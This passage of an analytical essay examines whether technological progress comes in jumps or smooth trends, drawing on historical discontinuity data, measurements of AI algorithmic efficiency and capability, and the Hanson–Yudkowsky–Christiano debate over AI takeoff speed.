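This assumes that spans would have kept growing by the same length each year. If we instead assume they would have kept growing by a constant percentage, the earlier trend was about 1.1% a year and the bridge came only 54 years early. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) acknowledges that the choice of trend affects the sizes of the jumps and even which bridges count as jumps.

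Measuring a jump in years of progress also gives enormous numbers when hardly any progress came before it. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, because for over 4,000 years nobody had built anything more than 20% taller than the tallest pyramid. Compared with the tallest freestanding structures that still stood in 1889, it was only 54 years ahead.

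Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a record that stands still for a century and then makes a century's normal progress at once does not count as a discontinuity. A technology could therefore advance entirely in steps, like a product in Kortum's model, without ever having a discontinuity.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years across 20 of them. Many were in data so sparse or irregular that nobody could have been confident about the trend beforehand. The researchers therefore labelled as "robust" the jumps they judged to be clear departures from an established trend. Ten events caused robust jumps of more than a century.

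| Event | Record | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second working transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
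| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

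Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one robust jump of this size. But the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, then studied those with usable data. AI Impacts therefore calls its rate a loose upper bound for similar technologies, though the true rate could be higher because some series were too short or sparse to show a jump clearly. Even in this sample, robust jumps of a century supplied only 14% of the average trend's total progress.

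Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looks for what the ten events have in common. Four of them involve crossing the Atlantic, and a new technology could not make the crossing until it had enough range. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. Aeroplanes got faster for another 16 years before one could fly that far without stopping, and that aeroplane was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

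The missile had to be a jump in speed for a similar reason. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out very fast. Grace calculates a minimum of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth. The previous record for delivering a weapon was 288 knots. Someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump, because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes.

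High-temperature superconductors and nuclear weapons both depended on new science. Physicists had thought their theory of superconductivity ruled it out above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later they found a related one that did so above 90 kelvin. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, and the American government spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices to develop them.

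Several other jumps happened because people pushed one feature to an extreme and accepted poor results on the rest. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun had a range of 75 miles but was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

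Jumps were much more common in narrow features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. Grace finds an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, robust and doubtful combined, for the 16 product features and 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The six trends that roughly tracked what a product was for, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day, had only two jumps in total, each equal to less than a century of progress at the previous rate.

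A jump is therefore a poor guide to an invention's importance. Penicillin caused no jump in progress against American syphilis deaths because it was not much more effective than the previous drug, though patients found it far easier to take. The *Great Eastern* was a ship four centuries ahead of the previous trend, but it had little practical value. The size of its jump also depends on the trend used, since the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that best fits Royal Navy ships.

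Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 ceramic and 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. This pattern would fit Hanson's view of growth on a much smaller scale, but some of the coincidence comes from the method. The researchers usually wait for two consecutive jumps before they accept that a trend has sped up, so any sharp acceleration first appears as a jump from the old trend. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check.

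Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, argued that nobody had yet shown a statistically reliable jump in a technology's performance. They pointed to evidence that performance improves exponentially in the long run, and warned that a fast-improving technology can seem to jump if data are missing between two points. Missing data may explain some of the 88 jumps, but surely not the one from nuclear weapons. The energy that explosives released per unit of weight had risen about fourfold in a thousand years, then rose more than 2,000-fold in 1945.

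### Waiting for the next record

Yin and Wang study when records occur and ignore their size. They arranged 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in chronological order and marked every attempt that beat all earlier ones. About 85% of the attempts were entries on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, and more than half of the tasks were to determine the structure of a particular group of proteins. The data therefore come mostly from many people working on the same well-defined problem, which is fairly unlike building ships.

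In all nine domains, the waits between records had a heavy tail, with a Pareto exponent between about 1 and 2, so a few very long waits contained a large share of all the attempts. The waits were also related to one another. A new record was more likely soon after the last one, and the longer people had gone without a record, the longer they still had to wait.

Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which every solution has very many components. Each component has a random score between 0 and 1, and a solution's performance is a weighted sum of the scores. Some attempts are radical resets, which draw new scores for all the components. The others are refinements, which start from the best solution so far and redraw the score of one component. People keep trying new versions of that component until they improve it, then move on to the next.

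Suppose someone has just started on a new component. The current version and the first new version are equally likely to be better, so the first try has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a record. If 50 tries have failed, the current version is the best of 51, and the next try has only a 1 in 52 chance. Failures suggest that the component is already good, so long waits tend to continue. After a success, the search moves to a new component where improvement is easy again, so records cluster.

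The same reasoning gives the number of records. The wait exceeds w attempts only if the current version is better than all w new ones, which has a chance of 1/(w+1). To find the average wait within a search of n attempts, we can add up these chances:

average wait ≈ 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n

number of records ≈ n / average wait ≈ n / ln n

If every attempt is a refinement, n attempts produce about n/ln n records, or about 145 in the first 1,000 attempts and 118 in the next 1,000. Kortum's model, where each attempt is an independent draw, gives 7.5 and 0.7. If each attempt had a constant chance of success, the second thousand would produce as many records as the first. The real data lie between the results of Kortum's model and those of a constant chance of success, as n/ln n does.

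Radical resets add only about ln n records. If half the attempts are resets, the formula gives about 72 records from refinement and three or four from resets in the first 1,000 attempts. Yin and Wang present the mixture of refinement and resets as the key to their results, but their main predictions still hold when every attempt is a refinement. Resets mostly affect the longest waits. Ordinary refinement can produce both standstills and clusters of records, so neither is good evidence for great inventions.

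The counts also don't measure how concentrated the gains are, because Yin and Wang count a tiny gain in a Kaggle score as one record, just like the discovery of a much better superconductor. They assume that a reset can change performance by more than all the accumulated refinements. If so, a few resets could supply much of the total improvement.

The model also predicts that progress is faster when people can see the best solution, since they need it to make refinements. Yin and Wang tested this with a series of programming contests. Records were about 2.3 times as frequent when entrants could see one another's solutions as when the organisers kept them hidden. The Cornish engineers, who published their engines' designs and performance, had a similar advantage. In contests where solutions stayed hidden, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone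 else's chance of setting one fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

### One-year advances in electronic components

A thousand attempts could take a week or a decade, so counting attempts does not measure time. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, measured progress by calendar year, using 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors. Their results on sudden gains cover 29 hand-picked capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips.

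For each capability, they found the level that only the best 1% of each year's products exceeded, and defined the frontier as the best such level so far. They counted an advance whenever the frontier had improved by more than about 26% since the last year with enough data, and grouped advances in consecutive years into one episode. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted only one year. Across 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, on average 79.3% of a window's improvement, measured in logarithms, came in the first year.

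Advances that came at random would produce even higher figures than these, so the figures are not strong evidence for sudden progress. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong found 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or 11%. If every year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of episodes would last one year, because the following year would usually bring no advance. Advances were slightly more common among the 29 chosen capabilities, which lowers the expected share to roughly 87%. The actual share was 77.8%, so advances came in consecutive years somewhat more often than chance would suggest.

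Starting each window with an advance has a similar effect. If windows started in randomly chosen years, the first year would account for a third of the gain on average, even if all progress came in rare leaps. If each window instead starts with an advance, all advances are the same size, and each later year has an 11% chance of another, then the first year accounts for about 89% of the gain on average. The reported share, 79.3%, is lower, perhaps because the frontier often made smaller gains in the next two years.

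M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried thresholds for an advance from 12% to a doubling. The share of episodes lasting one year stayed between 72% and 83%, so the result does not depend on the exact threshold of 26%. Chance could still explain it, because a high threshold makes advances rare, and rare advances seldom fall in consecutive years.

Steady improvement can also fall below the threshold. A component that improved by 20% every year would become six times better in ten years without a single advance. At 30% a year, every year would be an advance, and the whole history would count as one episode. Steady technologies therefore contribute at most one episode, while irregular ones can contribute many. If data for one year were missing, the component improving at 20% would appear to gain 44% in a single year, which would count as a one-year advance.

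Measuring progress by the best level so far can also create steps. Suppose a component improves by 10% a year, but in one year an unusual mix of products makes the measured level 40% higher than the trend. The best level so far rises by 54% that year, then stays flat for three years until the trend catches up. M'Hamdi and Jeong would record a one-year advance that supplied all of the gain in its window, although the technology improved steadily.

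Real components probably don't improve that steadily, but we can't tell from the two percentages how uneven their progress is. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they would need to compare their results with models of smooth progress and of rare random events. They did test the timing of advances in the wider set of capabilities, and once they allowed the rate of advance to change slowly, none of their four tests found a clear departure from random timing. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the clusters that Yin and Wang found, because several small records in quick succession may add up to one large advance in the yearly data, or to none.

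Advances were also hard to predict. M'Hamdi and Jeong first forecast them from the frontier's own history, then added twenty facts about the market, such as the number of competing manufacturers. The added facts made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years. Some of the data were sparse, so better measures might help, but none of the twenty helped predict advances the way rocket speeds could have helped predict the missile.

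### From uneven records to smooth cost curves

Wright's law and the cost trends studied by Farmer and Lafond look much smoother than these records, partly because of how often people measure. If a machine's performance rises by 41% once every five years and doesn't change in between, yearly data show four years without change and then a leap, while data taken every five years show steady exponential growth, with a doubling every decade. By AI Impacts' method the machine never jumps, because each leap brings exactly the progress that the trend predicts for five years.

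Even over longer intervals, though, progress in a single technology may not be smooth. If records came independently, a task expected to have 100 records would usually have between 90 and 110. Yin and Wang find much larger differences, which grow roughly in proportion to the average number of records. Some tasks get ahead of others in the same field and stay ahead, so more attempts do little to even out their record counts.

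Averages across many products and components rise more smoothly than records, because individual products and components jump at different times. A record reflects only the best product, which may be very different from what most people buy. For the median capability M'Hamdi and Jeong studied, only 4.4% of products reached half the frontier level. The first non-stop flight raised the record speed for crossing the Atlantic about fourfold, but if 1% of passengers had flown and the rest had gone by ship, the average passenger's speed would have risen by only about 3%.

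Cost is also a broader measure than speed or size. A builder can make an enormous ship that nobody needs, but if it sails partly empty, each ton it carries costs more. This breadth is probably one reason nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per weight but not clearly one in energy per dollar. The evidence on costs is thin, because AI Impacts studied few measures of cost. The real price of books seems to have dropped sharply after the invention of printing, but it had dropped by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment. Grace considers the price data too uncertain to say whether printing caused a jump.

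A measure that covers several technologies can be less smooth than the progress of each one. Ships and aeroplanes both became faster fairly gradually, but the record that combined them jumped when aeroplanes gained enough range to enter it. A forecaster in 1918 who extended the trend in ship speeds would have been wrong by a factor of about four, while one who followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have come much closer.

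## What AI's own record shows

Researchers can test explanations of AI progress by training models with old methods and measuring how much each improvement helped, which is impossible for railways. They also test new models constantly, so there are far more observations of what AI can do than there are for bridges or ships. Even so, people looking at the same AI data disagree about whether it shows a smooth trend or a few large steps.

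### Sources of the gains in training efficiency

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. Developers can lower the loss by training with more computation or better algorithms. An algorithm's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach the same loss. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of past models that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling its efficiency about every eight months.

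Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which algorithms were responsible. They took a small Transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and replaced one component at a time. Moving a step called normalisation within the network gave the biggest gain, a factor of 1.87. A better method of adjusting the model during training gave 1.67, a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and each of the other changes gave less than 1.2.

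These gains overlap. The separate gains from four of the changes multiply to 3.55, but a model with all four older components was only 1.33 times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse in a modern model than it did in its own time, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. Crediting each component with all the efficiency lost by removing it therefore overstates the total, as it did with the electric motor and the factory layout.

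At this small scale, all the changes they tested, including the Transformer itself, together improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.9. Published estimates for changes they couldn't test, such as better training data, raise the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

Most of the difference seems to come from two changes that help more as budgets grow. One is the switch to Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6–29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and LSTMs with 1.6–20.5 million. They then fitted the equation

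loss above the minimum = A × C^(−α)

where C is the computation used in training and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern Transformers, 0.089 for early ones and 0.067 for LSTMs. Because the Transformer's loss falls faster as C rises, an LSTM needs more and more extra computation to match it. The ratio between the two is proportional to

C^(α_Transformer/α_LSTM − 1)

With the fitted exponents, this power is between 0.33 and 0.39, so the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.1–2.4 with each tenfold increase in computation.

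The other change concerns how to divide additional computation between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it for a bigger model. By their rule, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.4 times as big and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that it was better to increase both equally, by about 3.2 times in this example. This breakthrough was unusual because it mostly corrected an error, which Kaplan's group had made partly because their models were so small.

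In the table, Gundlach and colleagues extend their results to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

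The two big changes account for 88% of the gains in this reconstruction. The reconstructed total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but even if small improvements made up the entire shortfall, the two big changes would still account for 72% of the total. The actual gains may also be smaller, since Parker Whitfill has argued that the usual estimates of algorithmic progress are about ten times too high.

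The reconstruction depends on a very long extrapolation. By a standard rule of thumb, training the largest Transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 operations, so the 2023 budget was about 65,000 times larger than anything Gundlach and colleagues tested. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two big changes accounted for most of it in both cases. More seriously, few people have studied how to train LSTMs at scale, so better settings might shrink the Transformer's advantage. It is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule.

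### One invention that looks like a trend

Computing budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Each year's Transformer would therefore appear to improve in efficiency by roughly 60–70% a year when compared with an LSTM, even if nobody had invented anything since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues put the figure at 63%. The same models would show no improvement when compared with an earlier Transformer.

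In the Spread economy, a single invention produced smooth growth because workshops adopted it gradually. AI developers adopted the Transformer quickly, but most of its benefit arrived over several years because it grew with their budgets. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, but this delay makes their results better evidence that the gains were concentrated than that they were sudden. Some of the gain was also due to the increased spending, since at 2017 budgets the Transformer was only about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM.

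Some evidence suggests that small improvements have mattered more than this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain any of this gain. Growing budgets can't explain it either, because developers now need far less computation to reach the same performance. A factor of 700 over seven years is about 2.5-fold a year, nearly as fast as Ho's estimate for the earlier period.

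This is hard to reconcile with the tiny gains Gundlach and colleagues found from changes to the Transformer after 2017. Their study ends in 2023 and doesn't test better training data, so later inventions or better data may explain much of the difference. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-2 inefficiently even by the standards of its time. The 88% is a share of the gains Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct between 2012 and 2023, and the share since then could be very different.

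A much smaller case also shows concentrated gains. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an AI system run about 100 successive experiments to improve an image-recognition model. One early idea produced roughly 80% of the improvement on one standard test. Dozens of later ideas achieved little until the researchers made changes that included giving the system access to published papers. This was only one run, and it started from a weak model. The first good idea usually has the most room for improvement, so its large share doesn't show that it was unusually good.

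### Whether capabilities follow a single trend

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures what models can do by how long the same tasks take human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's "time horizon" as the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance on a software task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR (2026) describes its original results as a smooth trend, with the longest horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

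Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that the same data could equally well show progress about to level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. They also proposed an explanation based on a single breakthrough, which was training models to reason step by step before answering:

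horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

The γs are constants, and each ability follows its own S-shaped curve. In Ge and colleagues' fit, base ability grew fastest in November 2024 and reasoning ability in June 2026. They prove that, in a simplified version of the model, the product of several S-curves that start at different times grows roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. A steady trend could therefore result from one breakthrough after another, much as Charles Jones suggests for American income.

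Part of the dispute is about whether to fit the horizon or its logarithm. METR fits the logarithm, so a doubling from one minute to two counts as much as a doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve to the horizon itself, so a five-minute error counts as much for a two-hour horizon as for a ten-minute one. The few recent models with long horizons therefore largely determine the shape of their curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that fitting an S-curve before growth has visibly slowed is unreliable, because small changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously.

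Later results quickly contradicted the single S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after that point, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling should have been no higher than about four and a half hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12. Even the low end of the 95% range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, is above the ceiling. METR had changed its set of tasks by then, so the comparison is rough.

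The forecast from the two-part model took longer to test because it stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, then levelled off. By May, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The predicted plateau has therefore not appeared on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

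Reasoning could still have been a breakthrough, as Ge and colleagues claimed, even if they were wrong about how soon its benefits would run out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight types of curve on four measures of capability, fitting each curve to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. (For METR's measure, Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon.) The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

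That result fits the view that growth is steady between changes of pace. It also resembles Grace's observation that jumps in old technologies often came with lasting changes in speed. But several other accelerating curves forecast almost as well. The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, one exponential curve with a doubling time of 4.8 months fits the whole period from June 2023 to February 2026. WeirdML had few early results, though, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

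The dates don't match perfectly either. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that improvement on its capability index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that improvement on METR's series sped up by 40% that October. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the first speedup. Reasoning also involved more than one change. Over the same few months, developers started to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, and let models spend more computation on each answer.

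### A faster pace at Anthropic

The best evidence of a more recent change comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

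Including unreleased models makes this look more like a change of pace than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one leap, at a model called Mythos, and no other change in speed. The unreleased models' scores rule out that explanation, and adding the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. As Park and Magee warned, missing data can make steady progress look like a jump.

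The size of the speed-up is less certain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR thinks either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

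*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. If the attribution to AI is correct, AI's help with research would be an example of what Hanson calls meta-innovation, an improvement in how people find and spread new ideas.

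Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helped write the scaling rule that Chinchilla replaced. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2026, he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He added that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of what models could do.

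Kaplan's statement is about the total contribution of algorithms, which can come from steps of any size. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes overall capability as training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A hundred successive 5% improvements in algorithms would produce about the same total gain as a single 130-fold improvement.

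The statement does weaken one explanation of recent progress. If most of it came from the Transformer's growing advantage at larger budgets, training budgets would have had to keep rising quickly. Kaplan's figure is only an upper limit and doesn't show how fast they rose, but together with METR's finding it suggests that developers have recently found important new algorithms. The number of these algorithms is unknown, and some may also work better at larger scales, as the Transformer did. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

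### How a threshold turns steady gains into a jump

Scores on individual tests often rise much more abruptly than these indexes. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. At launch, people could solve all of its environments, and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The same model scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the change of setup added almost 30 points.

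Even the rise to 70.3% could have come from steady improvement. Epoch AI combines test results using a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly. In its simplest form, this is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose every question on a test is equally difficult and ability rises by the same amount each month. If the score rises from 1% to 70% over eight months, the monthly scores in between are 2%, 4%, 7%, 13%, 23%, 37% and 54%. In the eight months before that, the same improvement in ability would have raised the score from about 0.004% to 1%, which nobody would have noticed.

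Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so scores rise more gradually. But scores can rise more sharply on tasks with many steps. A model that must complete 100 steps without a mistake succeeds 0.6% of the time if it errs on 5% of steps, 37% if it errs on 1%, and 74% if it errs on 0.3%.

This calculation shows that the ARC-AGI-3 scores are compatible with steady progress, but two observations eight months apart can't distinguish a gradual trend from a sudden breakthrough. METR's time horizon avoids part of the problem because it measures the task difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time, so it can keep rising as long as METR has harder tasks.

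A jump caused by a threshold can still matter a great deal, as it did when aeroplanes gained enough range to cross the Atlantic. A company may have no use for an AI system that finishes a job 10% of the time but rely heavily on one that finishes it 95% of the time.

### A large step in theory

AI has also produced a result that was clearly a large single step, though in mathematics rather than in AI performance. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether some choice of true or false for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Checking every possibility takes up to 2^n attempts. Over several decades, researchers found methods that reduced the 2 to about 1.31. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that this kind of progress had a limit, because any method would need time that grows exponentially with n.

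OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on 26 October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the work came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own version, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core of it on 16 October without human input. The 2^o(n) in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Lowering the 1.31 to another fixed number above 1 could not have achieved this.

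The immediate consequences were mostly theoretical. Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, in many proofs that other problems are hard, and those results have lost their support. The refutation does not by itself provide a faster way to solve practical problems. For example, a hypothetical method that needs 2^(100n/log₂ n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would be faster than the older 1.31^n methods only for problems with more than about 10^77 variables. If the 100 were a 5, it would be faster from about 7,000 variables.

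The hypothesis also concerned the hardest possible cases. Chip designers and software engineers already solve some 3-SAT problems with very large numbers of variables, because these problems have structure that their programs can exploit. A better method for the hardest cases may not help them much. It may still lead to useful techniques, but six weeks is too soon to judge, given how long steam and electricity took to affect productivity.

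The proof is also weak evidence that AI improved suddenly. A proof is either complete or it isn't, so even a gradually improving model would go from failing at this problem to solving it in one step. Two companies' models solved it within a short time, which suggests that the problem had come within reach of the leading models in general.

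## What each view implies for forecasts of transformative AI

"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing in 2008 about how suddenly it would arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano has since taken over as the main defender of gradual change.

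### Three arguments about takeoff

In a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that one AI team could leave all the others far behind only if AI progress came in unusually large lumps. He thinks most of the value of innovation, in AI as in other fields, comes from many small advances, though he accepts that there have been exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. He concludes that AI's abilities will be spread across the world instead of belonging to one dominant system, but he still expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all workers.

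Yudkowsky puts much more weight on the origin of humans. Human and chimpanzee brains are biologically similar, yet humans became vastly more capable quickly by evolutionary standards. As *MIRI Conversations* explains, this suggests that intelligence may have a "secret sauce". If AI is not very useful without it, the developer who finds it could go from unimpressive systems to superhuman ones before the economy has changed much.

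Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that economic growth will accelerate before the most powerful AI systems exist. He reasons that a slightly worse version of such a system is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that it would still be valuable enough to speed up growth enormously. He thinks the chimpanzee example is weak because evolution did not select for the ability to invent things, and so left large gains unused. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such gains earlier. Still, he gives fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

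So far Christiano's first premise has held up better than his second. AI was clearly useful before it was superhuman. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. But AI has not yet visibly sped up growth.

### Evidence that could change Hanson's mind

Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence that progress comes in large bursts. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using what people had learned about the game, and quickly surpassed earlier programs. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one large earthquake, shouldn't much change our estimate of the usual size, though two large AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

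His reply works only if such an advance was fairly likely under his own theory. Suppose AlphaGo Zero had a 10% chance under his theory and a 50% chance under Yudkowsky's. One such advance would then multiply the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's theory by 5, and two independent ones would multiply them by 25.

Hanson also proposed watching citations, since larger advances should attract more of them. If AI advances are unusually unequal in size, citations should be unusually unequal across AI papers. A paper in *Science* had found that citations follow nearly the same lognormal curve in most disciplines once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine-learning papers to fit that curve.

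If citations to AI papers followed the same curve as citations in other fields, that would be weak evidence that AI advances are distributed like advances elsewhere. The passage that Hanson quotes from *Science* partly attributes the curve to scientists' tendency to cite papers that others already cite. That tendency could produce similar curves in fields where the advances themselves differ. Hanson acknowledges that citations might reflect only an advance's rank within its field, though he thinks this unlikely. Silverberg and Verspagen also found that citations are much less unequal than money values. An unusually unequal curve for AI would be stronger evidence, because citation habits could not explain it so easily.

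### Christiano's test

By Christiano's definition, as AI Impacts restates it, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by today's standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

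The test measures how fast growth accelerates, and a smooth trend can fail it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for people and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles in a single year when AI produces about as much as people do at the start of that year. If human output grows by 3% a year, total output grows by about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in the four years before. Output therefore rises 2.2-fold over those four years, so the takeoff is slow.

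If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, total output doubles in a year that begins with AI output at only 12% of human output. In the two years before that, total output grows by about 4% and then 14%. Over the four years before the doubling year, it grows by only about 26% in total. Takeoff is therefore fast by Christiano's test, even though AI output grows at a constant rate.

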